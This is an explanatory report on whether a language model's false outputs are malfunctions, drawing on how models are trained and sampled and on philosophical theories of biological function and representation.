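# Is a false output a malfunction of a language model?

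## The claim that false outputs are normal operation

A language model is a trained system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and generates text by choosing from them. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They answer questions, draft documents and write code, and now and then they produce a statement that is fluent, specific and false. The common name for this is "hallucination", and it persists in recent systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 reports that it is more accurate overall than its predecessor and also hallucinates factual claims slightly more often. (Both can be true, because a model that declines fewer questions can collect more right answers and more wrong ones.)

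Some writers treat false outputs as faults. Others, including some of the people who build language models, hold that a model exists to produce probable text, that a false sentence can be probable, and that a model that produces one is therefore working normally. This claim covers any generated text that would be false if someone read it as a statement of fact, whatever the cause. Whether it is right depends partly on how the models work and partly on the older philosophical question of what it takes for a thing to have a function, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and what it takes for that thing to malfunction.

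### How developers build a chat assistant

In the first stage, pre-training, developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are roughly words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The philosopher Ethan Landes gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I knocked my pencil off of my" in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (2025). A model might put 50% on "desk", 10% on "table", 5% on "notebook" and almost nothing on "legislate".

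Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the document, then nudges the parameters so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that in fact occurred. Truth does not appear in the formula. A false sentence in the training text counts exactly as much as a true one of the same length and predictability, and, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, no statement in the text comes with a label marking it true or false. Developers can still favour some texts over others. The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its training, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe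 pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with extra weight on documents of higher quality, followed by a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge.

Pre-training produces a base model, a language model that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. A base model continues text, so if the text is a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper.

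Post-training covers all later training that rewards some answers over others. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as before. Next comes training on preferences, where each example holds a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the model shifts towards the chosen kind. Anthropic employs crowd workers to select preferred answers. For their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues instead took the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model.

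A third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. Olmo 3's developers used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and another language model scored answers that couldn't be checked automatically. So this stage does reward correctness, which is not part of the pre-training formula, at least for some kinds of question. Pre-training still takes most of the time. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 47 days, compared with 9 for post-training.

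A trained model produces only probabilities for the next token, and a further step, sampling, turns them into text. The software could always take the most probable token, but *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) notes that models in practical use do not work this way. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), the company's software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of those at random. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, they got three titles, all wrong.

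The model is one part of a larger product. The company puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. It may also filter inputs and outputs, as Nautilus' *When AI Hallucinates* (2023) describes, and it runs the system on servers with several types of chip. Any of these parts can introduce an error that does not come from the model's parameters.

### The argument

An early and often repeated statement of the claim comes from the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, in their 2023 essay *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*. Their example is ChatGPT stating that the population of Mars is 2.5 billion. They argue that this is not a pathology, because the system is "behaving exactly as it was designed to" when it makes up plausible responses from its training data and guesses where the data run out. They prefer the word "bullshit", which the philosopher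 Harry Frankfurt used for speech made without concern for whether it is true. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater use the same word, and summarise their case in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*.

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A thing malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is for.
2. A language model is for producing probable text.
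3. A false output can be perfectly probable text.
4. So a false output need not be a malfunction.

Premise 2, as worded, allows a language model to have purposes other than producing probable text, so the conclusion does not follow. A watch can be both a timekeeper and an ornament, and a stopped watch has malfunctioned even if it still looks good. The argument needs the stricter reading of premise 2, that producing probable text is a language model's only purpose.

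Writers support that stricter reading on different grounds. Bergstrom and Ogbunu appeal to design, arguing that the makers built a system to impress and persuade without taking care to maximise truth. Landes appeals to the mechanism, writing that "the key function of the key engine" of any such model is to predict the next word. The software consultancy Scott Logic, in a September 2024 article, appeals to training, which it says targets plausible next words and never truth. One of these grounds can hold without the others. A company might want true answers but have little except next-token prediction to train with, or it might train for correct answers and sell the result as a tool for writing fiction. *Humility and Hallucinations* (2026), a column in the college newspaper The Bachelor, raises the objection that the makers surely care about truth, since unreliable models would not support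 an industry of this size. It replies that the people who grade outputs in post-training tend to reward confidence and clarity. This addresses what training rewards but leaves open whether the makers' wishes help determine what the model is for.

The conclusion also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one, step 4, is that a false output *need not* be a malfunction, though some may be. Bergstrom and West state the stronger one in *The Nature of Bullshit*, a lesson from a 2025 online course, where they write that when a language model fabricates a falsehood, "that is not a malfunction at all". A single false output caused by a broken machine would refute the stronger version but not step 4.

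Refuting premise 2 would also not be enough to show that false outputs are malfunctions, because premise 1 gives only a necessary condition for malfunction. An umbrella that turns inside out in a hurricane fails to keep its owner dry, even though there may be nothing wrong with it.

### What the word "hallucination" implies

Much of the case that false outputs are normal operation began as an objection to the words used to describe them. Bergstrom and Ogbunu observe that in medicine, both "hallucination" and the milder term "confabulation" refer to states that arise when an organism's sensory or cognitive machinery malfunctions. Applying either word to a language model suggests that the model normally produces true outputs and has malfunctioned when it produces a false one.

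According to Scott Logic, if false outputs are abnormal, some abnormal condition should explain each one, and some mechanism should prevent them under normal conditions. When a picture falls off its hook, the cause may be a bent nail, and a sound hook would have prevented the fall by transferring the picture's weight to the wall. Rolling six sixes in a row with a fair die is rare, but it needs no special explanation, and nothing in the die works to prevent it. On this account, language models resemble the die, since a falsehood often disappears when the user trivially rewords the prompt or runs it again.

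The comparison depends on premise 2 more than it seems to. A falling picture counts as a breakdown because the hook is for holding pictures up, while rolling six sixes does not, because a die is not for landing on any particular number. Anyone who thinks an assistant is for giving correct answers will group it with the hook and see the random draw as one way it can fail. Whether models contain any mechanism that holds falsehoods back is a separate, empirical question.

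A stronger claim accompanies the complaint: everything a language model produces is hallucination. Its best-known form is a December 2023 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied to his blog. Karpathy called the models "dream machines" and wrote that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do" (large language models). He added that people use the word only when they judge the output factually incorrect. A few weeks earlier, Nautilus had supported the claim by saying that the models have no state of non-hallucination, which would involve checking a statement against some outside perception. The claim was still in circulation in April 2026, when The Bachelor wrote that language models "always make stuff up", most of which happens to be true.

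Pearson (2024), in *Why "Hallucination"?*, traces two uses of the word in computer science. In text processing, John Tait wrote in 1982 of a "hallucination of matches" when a program called FRUMP found in a text what it was built to look for, regardless of what the text contained. Tait considered this a defect and thought it would have been better for the program to return no analysis. In image processing, the word referred to the whole procedure. Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for generating clean fingerprint patterns from random input, and Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it around 2000 for every pixel their software added to a blurred face, whether or not the real face looked like that. Karpathy's remark follows the second use, although the everyday complaint that "the chatbot hallucinated" comes from the first.

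Taken literally, the claim is that the same procedure produces both true and false outputs. That seems right, but it does not settle what the procedure is for. An archer's hits and misses come from the same draw, yet the archer is trying to hit the target. OpenAI's position shows how little follows from the claim, since the company denies that hallucinations are a mysterious glitch, on the grounds that it can describe the statistics that produce them, but still works to reduce them. Karpathy conceded, The Decoder reports, that hallucinations can be a problem when the model serves as a personal assistant. If so, the claim might hold for a bare model but not for the product built on it.

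### Four test cases

Four cases make it possible to compare the answers that different accounts of function give.

In case 1, a base model, which has not been post-trained to answer questions, receives the words "The capital of Australia is" and continues with "Sydney". The capital is Canberra. Either the model gave "Sydney" the highest probability, or it gave, say, 70% to "Canberra" and 20% to "Sydney", and random sampling picked "Sydney", as it would in about one run in five.

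In Case 2, a lawyer asks an assistant for precedents, and it supplies a decision that no court ever issued, complete with parties, court and year. Scott Logic mentions a New York lawyer whose brief cited six such cases. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn's analysis for Stanford, in which she found that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases where someone filed AI hallucinations with a court. The example fits OpenAI's account of where falsehoods come from. Citations follow a strict format, which a model learns well, as it learns spelling. Whether a particular decision exists is more like a pet's birthday, an arbitrary and rarely repeated fact that no pattern reveals.

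In case 3, a user asks an assistant for a short story, and the story contains the sentence "She had lived all her life in Sydney, the capital of Australia." Read as a statement of fact, this is as false as the output in case 1, but it is part of the fiction the user asked for.

In case 4, a numerical routine on the server is faulty, and answers turn into gibberish. This happened to ChatGPT on February 20, 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), an update introduced a bug that made low-level routines return incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips, so the system picked slightly wrong numbers for its tokens. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes an example, a question that begins "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". Most gibberish is too garbled to be false, but a similar fault can also produce a clear false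 statement. In 2025, Anthropic found a bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. If that bug had removed "Canberra" when it was the most probable token in the sentence about Australia, the model could have produced "Sydney", the same output as in case 1.

The dispute is over cases 1 and 2, and cases 3 and 4 serve as controls. Hardly anyone would call the story a malfunction or the server fault normal operation, so an account of function that implies either conclusion needs further justification.

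The next section covers premise 1, which ties malfunction to function. It describes the rival accounts of what functions are and distinguishes failing from malfunctioning. The section after it is about living things and whether they can form a false representation with nothing broken. If they can, step 4 might survive even if language models are for telling the truth. The section on artifacts and software then covers whether a program that runs exactly as written can malfunction.

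Most of the rest of this report is about premise 2, because there are several candidates for what gives a language model a function. The section on pre-training discusses prediction as the function of a base model. It also covers premise 3, since a falsehood that rarely appears in the training text may not be probable text. The section on post-training discusses whether rewarding correct answers adds a second function, and the section on the parts of a model discusses whether a component could malfunction while the whole model still produces probable text. The last two candidates are the intentions of designers and the purposes of users.

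## What functions are and how things fail at them

Premise 1 is that a thing malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is for. Philosophers have worked out what "for" might mean mostly by thinking about organs. The ancient physician Galen already explained the parts of living things by what they contribute to the activities of the whole organism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*.

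The usual example in the modern debate is the heart. It pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and almost everyone agrees that pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect. A theory of function has to explain this difference. If it is to help decide what counts as a malfunction, it must also explain how a heart that cannot pump can still have the function of pumping. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, observe that teeth may never pulp food and nutcrackers may never crack nuts, so stating a thing's function means mentioning an event that may never happen.

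### Functions that come from history

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a test for functions. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their having hearts. Hearts also make noise, but that is not why animals have them, so making noise is not their function. The test also works for things people make. *Function and Teleology*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of biology, gives the example of windshield wipers, which are on a car because they can remove water from the glass.

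Christopher Boorse described a case that passes both parts of Wright's test but does not seem to involve a function. A hose leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is surely not its function. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected to Wright's "because". He agreed that the heart is not there because it makes noise, but added that in any ordinary causal sense it is not there because it pumps blood either. A particular heart that has never pumped also fails the test on a literal reading, since circulation is not a consequence of its being there. Wright could answer that the test concerns hearts in general, but then he must explain what makes the useless heart a heart.

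The selected-effect theory tries to supply both missing pieces, the "because" and the membership, from history. Karen Neander, who defended it as an analysis of what biologists mean, held in 1991 that an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Ruth Millikan's version, which takes up two chapters of a 1984 book, is more general. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, sketches it roughly like this. An item A has F as its "proper function" if one of two conditions holds:

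1. A is a copy (or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that did F, partly thanks to the features that A has copied from them, and A exists because they did F.
2. A is the product of an earlier device that has the function of doing F, and that normally does F by producing things like A.

A human heart meets condition 1. Hearts in earlier animals pumped blood, which kept the animals alive long enough to have offspring that inherited the genes for building hearts. The earlier hearts also thumped, but the thumping didn't help pass on the genes. Condition 2 covers things that may be the first of their kind. Millikan calls their functions "derived" because they come from whatever produced the things.

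Neither condition requires A to be able to do F, so the theory allows a heart to have a function it cannot perform. This is the theory's main attraction for anyone who wants to talk about malfunction. The philosopher Justin Garson explains in *Functions and Populations* (2024) that a trait's history determines whether it has a function and which one, while its present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function.

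One old objection to Millikan's definition of "function" in terms of selection is that the word can't mean anything about selection, because William Harvey discovered what the heart does in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word. Her definition is like the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, which is true whether or not the people who drink water know any chemistry.

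Cummins had a more technical objection. An animal has a heart because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one, and natural selection can't alter a plan. It can only weed out the animals that carry bad ones. So the usefulness of pumping doesn't explain why this animal has a heart. Garson largely agrees about the individual. He doubts that selection can explain why a particular zebra has stripes, but it can explain why stripes are found among zebras at all, and he takes this to be what biologists want to know when they ask what stripes are for. (The leading answer is that they deter biting flies.)

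In *Etiological Theories of Function*, Buller (1998) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the theory, which differ in how much selection they require. The strong version requires that the trait was selected over alternatives, while the weak version requires only that it contributed to the ancestors' fitness and that their descendants inherited it. If every ancestral heart had pumped equally well, pumping would be the heart's function only on the weak version.

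Both versions concern things that reproduce. Garson has argued in several works, including a 2019 book, that limiting functions to such things is arbitrary. Neurons don't have offspring, but some outlast others in the same brain because of what they do. A baby may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, so the piercing cry becomes a habit. In Garson's view, these are selection processes too, and they create new functions within a single lifetime.

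Critics answered that this theory gives functions to too many things. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion, or that an eroded rock has malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. The critics then imagined rocks in a heap or a tumbler, where they grind each other down. In Garson's 2024 version, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population whose members affect one another through their use of common resources. Rocks in a tumbler don't use common resources, so this version gives their hardness no function. Garson points out that the older theory has the same problem, since clay crystals may go through a form of natural selection and nobody gives them functions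 either.

Garson's extension implies that a trait shaped in more than one stage can acquire two conflicting functions. The brain's reward system has the evolved function of pursuing food and sex, but in an addict it may also acquire the function of pursuing cocaine, which interferes with the first. Garson considers this a discovery about functions rather than a flaw in his theory. The section on pre-training covers whether training a language model is a selection process in the required sense.

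### Functions that come from what things do now

Cummins thought that biologists use functions to explain something else altogether, namely how a complicated system manages to do what it does. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker on it can do some simpler task, and that task is the worker's function on the line, whatever else he does all day. In general, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if two things are true:

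- x is able to φ in s, and
- A gives an adequate explanation of how s can ψ, and does so partly by citing x's ability to φ.

For example, x might be the heart, s the circulatory system, φ-ing pumping, and ψ-ing transporting food, oxygen and wastes. This is a causal-role function, which does not depend on history.

The definition makes functions relative to what someone is explaining. The mammalian circulatory system has a characteristic sound, and an explanation of that sound would cite the heart's beating, so it seems that making noise could be a function of the heart. Cummins considers this case and answers that the explanation is hardly worth giving in functional terms, because the capacities of the parts (making noises) are so similar to the capacity of the whole (making a noise) and the organisation that links them is so simple. He admits that this makes the appropriateness of function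 talk a matter of degree, which "may be philosophically disappointing, but there is no help for it".

Cummins's theory requires that x be *able* to φ, so a thing cannot have a function that it cannot perform. A heart that has lost the ability to pump no longer has the function of pumping. Millikan considers this fatal to the theory as an account of purpose, because a defective can opener is still for opening cans, even if it won't open one "no matter how you force it". She also points out that clouds have a function by Cummins's definition, since they produce rain in the water cycle, although they have no purpose. But Cummins had said in a footnote that he was setting aside what designers and users intend, and in a later paper Millikan treats her notion of function and his as two different notions that both appear useful in biology. Garson makes a similar distinction. In what he calls the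 minimal sense of function, a crushed kneecap isn't malfunctioning. It has only changed, and it now supports different activities.

In papers of the 1970s, Boorse tried to keep a standard of correct functioning without appealing to the past. He compared an organ with those of contemporary organisms in a reference class, a group with a uniform design, such as members of a species of the same sex and age group. An organ's function is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. An organ whose efficiency is well below typical counts as diseased. Bigelow and Pargetter include this account among the "goal theories", with survival and reproduction as the goals.

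On Boorse's account, a heart can have a function it cannot perform, provided that most hearts in the reference class can perform it. But if an epidemic weakened almost every heart, weak pumping would become typical, and the sick hearts would count as normal. Millikan raises the reverse problem for any theory that relies on typical cases. Most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, but attracting a mate is still their function. A defender can average over a longer period, so that one epidemic doesn't shift the average, but this begins to look like an appeal to history. Garson has argued that the most influential ahistorical theories all tacitly rely on history. Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson misinterprets those theories.

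### Failing, malfunctioning and being badly designed

A man releases many millions of sperm at a time, and it is rare for more than one to fertilise an egg. On the selected-effect theory, the function of each sperm is to fertilise an egg, because the few that succeeded passed on the genes for making sperm. A healthy sperm that dies on the way has failed without malfunctioning, since nothing was wrong with it. Close to 100% of sperm fail, so frequent failure does not show that a thing is defective or that it has some other function.

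A heart with a diseased valve also fails, or does its job badly, but because of a defect in the heart itself. Failure of this kind is malfunction. A defect is a departure from the state a thing is supposed to be in. On the selected-effect theory, that state is roughly the structure that enabled earlier hearts to pump. Boorse would define that state by the structure of other hearts alive today.

We also need a standard for a thing's surroundings, since it may fail only because it is in the wrong place. Millikan imagines a mouse called Amos, who is good at escaping from cats, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide. Failing to escape in those conditions doesn't make Amos defective. "Normal conditions" can't mean the average conditions mice are in, because if someone moved all the other mice into outer space, a vacuum would become the normal condition for a mouse. Millikan concludes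 that the relevant conditions are something like those in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them survive.

The blind spot of the human eye is a design flaw rather than a malfunction ("design" is a figure of speech for what natural selection produced). In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a gap in the retina, and the eye cannot detect light that falls on this gap. An octopus has no such gap because its fibres run behind the cells. Every healthy human eye has a blind spot, so when a small object disappears in it, the eye fails to register the object even though the eye is in exactly the state human eyes are supposed to be in. A human eye without a blind spot would be a better eye, but it would be abnormal by the standard of descent. Calling something a design flaw compares it with a better possible design,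 whereas calling it a malfunction means it falls short of its actual design.

Some writers use these terms more loosely. Garson explains failing to function as malfunctioning. Taken strictly, this would mean that a sperm malfunctions even if only bad luck keeps it from fertilizing an egg. The loose usage matters little for hearts, but it obscures most of the dispute about language models.

Suppose that the function of an assistant, or even a base model, is to tell the truth. If the model in case 1 gave "Canberra" a 70% probability and random sampling picked "Sydney", the output might be a failure like the sperm's. The invented court decision in case 2 might be more like the blind spot, if no model of this design could have learned which decisions exist. The faulty numerical routine in case 4 is like the diseased valve. So someone can believe that language models have the function of telling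 the truth and still deny that most of their false outputs are malfunctions.

### Is a heart that cannot pump still a heart?

All of this assumes that a defective thing keeps its function. In 2000 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that the selected-effect theory cannot allow for malfunction, though its supporters had long claimed that only their theory could explain it.

Davies's argument depends on which hearts the theory is about. Natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, so the kind with the right history includes only hearts that can pump. Similarly, when soot darkened the trees of industrial England, selection favoured dark peppered moths, and a pale moth doesn't belong to the favoured kind just because it also has coloured wings. A heart that cannot pump lacks the property that defines the favoured kind, so it doesn't have the function of pumping and can't malfunction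 by not pumping. If the theorist widens the kind to include every heart, Davies answers that selection did not favour the wider kind, so its history sets no standard for its members.

*Norms of Nature*, Metapsychology's review of the book in which Davies developed the argument, restates it with hearts as the example. It concludes that any standard we apply to an incapacitated heart comes from our own interests.

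The reply is that an item's descent determines its kind, whether or not the item succeeds. When hearts that pumped became common, a way of building hearts spread, and it occasionally produces a bad one. The bad heart comes from the same line of ancestors as the good one and also exists because earlier hearts pumped. Millikan's condition 1 requires only that things in the past did F and that a process of copying leads from them to the present item.

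The reply is easiest to accept for a heart that once pumped and then fell ill. Even if something must be able to pump to become a heart, it would take a further argument to show that it stops being one when it loses that ability. The reply is harder to accept for hearts that were defective from the start. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a mutation in a single gene, TBX5, often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart still developed by nearly the same steps as its ancestors, and it seems reasonable to call it a malformed heart. The answer becomes unclear when development departs further from those steps. Millikan conceded in 1984 that there may be no sharp line between a malformed eye and "a glob of misplaced organic matter" on the forehead.

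That vagueness is an acceptable drawback, since most words for kinds of things are vague. Davies would prefer to give up the idea that nature contains malfunctions. If he is right, a false output is trivially not a malfunction in the biological sense, but neither is a heart attack. This would not help people who say that language models are working normally when they produce falsehoods, because they mean to contrast those falsehoods with real breakdowns.

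### Swampman

If a thing's functions depend on its descent, then something without descent should have no functions. The standard test case for history-based theories of function comes from a story the philosopher Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson used the story to argue that Swampman's words and thoughts would at first mean nothing, because he had never learned them from anything.

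In Millikan's version, scattered molecules happen to form a double of the reader. On her theory, the thing in its chest pumps blood, but circulating blood is not its function, because it is not a copy of anything and nothing with a function produced it. The double, she writes, "falls under no norms". If one of its valves began to leak the next day, nothing would have malfunctioned. Many people find this absurd. A cardiologist would treat the valve regardless of how the patient came to exist, and on Cummins's theory the double's heart has the function of pumping from its first beat.

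She gives what she calls a brazen answer, that the double's heart is like fool's gold. It has all the marks by which people recognise a purpose, but it has no purpose. In the actual world nothing so complex has ever come into existence without the right kind of history, so the marks are reliable and we have had no reason to develop intuitions that separate them from purpose. This is a fair defence of a definition intended to capture what functions are in nature, but it is less convincing to anyone who thinks the theory should explain why the cardiologist is right to see something wrong with the valve. Garson's extension softens the result slightly, because Swampman would presumably begin to acquire functions as soon as he learned anything or some of his neurons outlasted others.

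The case does establish that, on any theory based on history, two physically identical things can differ in function. If a random number generator happened to print exactly the parameters of a trained language model, the resulting model would produce the same sentences with the same probabilities, but on the selected-effect theory it would have no function. On that theory, a model's function depends on how its parameters came about, so we cannot tell what it is for from the mechanism of next-token prediction or the quality of its outputs alone.

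### What follows if a model is not for telling the truth

Suppose that no function of a language model is truth-directed. Then, by premise 1, no output is a malfunction *simply because it is false*, but something may still have malfunctioned when a false output appears. Similarly, the heart is not for making any particular sound, so an unusual sound is not itself a malfunction. But a murmur may come from a leaking valve, and valves are for preventing leaks. Other murmurs come from healthy hearts. Likewise, some falsehoods could come from a broken part and others from a model in good order, and no one could tell which from the sentence alone. This is enough for the weaker conclusion that a false output need not be a malfunction, but not for Bergstrom and West's stronger one.

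The "thing" in Premise 1 could also be a part of a system. Cummins observes that each kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even though a person can get by with only one. If one kidney is diseased, it is malfunctioning even though the body still removes waste adequately. Likewise, some part of a model might fail at its own task while the model goes on producing probable text, so expected output doesn't show that every part is working.

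It also doesn't follow that the model is working normally, because only a thing with a function can work normally. In Garson's example, a rock without valuable minerals may disappoint a prospector, but it is neither working normally nor malfunctioning. Bergstrom and Ogbunu claim that ChatGPT behaves as it was designed to when it makes things up. Showing that the system isn't for telling the truth is not enough to support that claim, because they also need to show what it is for.

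Finally, malfunction may not be the only way for something to go wrong. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* argues that the mistakes organisms make are a distinct phenomenon, not just a kind of malfunction. If that is correct, premise 1 can still be true, and a false output can be a mistake even though nothing in the model is broken. An animal can make this kind of error when it misrepresents what is in front of it despite having healthy senses and a healthy brain.

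## False representations without malfunction

A frog snaps at a speck of dirt blowing past. It seems to have mistaken the dirt for a fly, which would mean that some signal in its brain was false even though its eyes and brain were working normally. But the signal may mean only that something small and dark is moving, in which case it was true and the frog was unlucky. Whether a healthy animal can misrepresent its surroundings depends on what determines the meaning of its signals.

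Teleosemantic theories say that representations get their truth conditions from functions. A truth condition is the way the world has to be for a representation to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) motivates these theories with a problem about error. Suppose a belief were simply about whatever causes it. Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief she usually forms when she sees a cat. Small foxes are then among the causes of that belief, so it must be the belief that a cat *or a small fox* is present, and it is true. By the same reasoning, no belief could be false. Functions offer a solution because a thing can have a function it is not performing, as a diseased heart does.

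### From functions to truth conditions

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have three alarm calls. They run into trees when they hear the first, look up when they hear the second, and look down when they hear the third. According to David Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, these responses determine what the calls represent. Running into a tree helps a monkey survive if a leopard is nearby, so the first call is true when there is a leopard. By the same reasoning, the second is true when there is an eagle and the third when there is a snake.

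Ruth Millikan's version of the idea is the most general. It requires a producer that makes the signal and a user (Millikan's word is "consumer") that responds to it, and selection or learning must have fitted the two to each other. For the frog, the steps are these:

1. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue uses it.
2. The function of the tongue mechanism is to get food into the frog, because that is what earlier ones did that helped frogs survive and reproduce.
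3. When earlier ones succeeded in the usual way, part of the explanation is that there was food at the place and time of the signal.
4. So the signal's truth condition is that there is frog food at that place and time. If there is none, the signal is false.

The third step is about what explains past successes, which may have been rare. A beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn others, and they dive. Even if most slaps were false alarms, a slap would still mean danger, because only the slaps that coincided with danger explain why beavers still dive when they hear one.

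A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive. The direction and distance that the other bees then fly depend on one part of the dance, the waggle run. The bees find nectar if it is where they fly to, and this fixes a rule that pairs each possible dance with a location. Millikan (1990) gives part of this rule in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*: a bee is to angle its dance 10 degrees off the vertical if and only if there is a good supply of nectar 10 degrees off the line from the hive to the sun. Since the rule covers every angle, even a dance that no bee has performed before has a truth condition. If a gardener cuts the flowers down while the dancer is flying home, the dance is false, although nothing is wrong with the dancer or the bees that follow its directions.

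Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that this explains how signals track the world but not how they can be true or false, since a correlation with a function added to it is still only a correlation. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Millikan doesn't build truth out of correlation. The number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age, but that is a statistical fact about many trees, and the rings have no function that depends on the match. A particular bee dance is *supposed* to correspond to the nectar's location, because the other bees' foraging depends on it, so that one dance can fail to meet a standard. That seems enough for truth and falsity in a modest sense, though it does not show that bees have beliefs.

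### Fly, food or dark speck

Fred Dretske had proposed a different account in 1986, on which a state misrepresents when it has the function of indicating something but fails to do so. In his sense of the word, a state *indicates* that something is the case only if, given suitable background conditions, the state guarantees that it is, so nothing can indicate falsely.

Dretske tried the proposal on ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the bar magnet has produced a false representation in a healthy bacterium. But if their function is to indicate the local magnetic north, they have indicated it correctly. Dretske thought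 that nothing about the bacteria decides between these descriptions. He concluded that only creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing have representations with definite contents, but by 1988 he appears to have dropped that as a general requirement.

Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem for the frog in 1990. If all the flies in a pond are small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things there are flies, then snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other, and selection seems unable to settle which of them the frog's signal is about. This is the indeterminacy problem. Karen Neander described another form of it, which does not depend on this perfect overlap. An antelope's altered haemoglobin lets it take up more oxygen, so it can live on higher ground, where richer pasture makes it healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these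 effects. In the same way, it favoured the frog's visual system for responding to dark specks, for helping the frog catch them, and for feeding it.

Neander's own theory starts from the system that produces the signal. A sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents what it is supposed to be a response to. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion. It cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there, and a frog that snaps at dirt has made no error. But a frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, and its signals are false because part of its brain is broken.

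| Account | What the frog's signal means | Healthy frog snaps at dirt | Brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food is there | False, no malfunction | False, with a malfunction |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is there | True | False, with a malfunction |
| Manolo Martínez | A fly is there | False, no malfunction | False, with a malfunction |

On Neander's theory, then, a frog's false signals are mostly malfunctions of whatever produced them. Her 1995 paper, *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning*, links the two ideas in its title, but even her theory allows misrepresentation without malfunction. Colour-contrast illusions and unusual lighting can make a person with good eyesight see red where there is none, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as misrepresentation on her theory.

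Neander's account fits the way scientists explain vision, in which an animal registers an object's surface features before anything deeper. Millikan's seems to attribute too much to the frog. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one when a crow is nearby, so Neander objected that on Millikan's theory the signal should mean something like "uninfected food, with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a signal only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and crows. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the signal's meaning depend partly on the producer's abilities, whereas the theory had seemed to rest on the user's needs.

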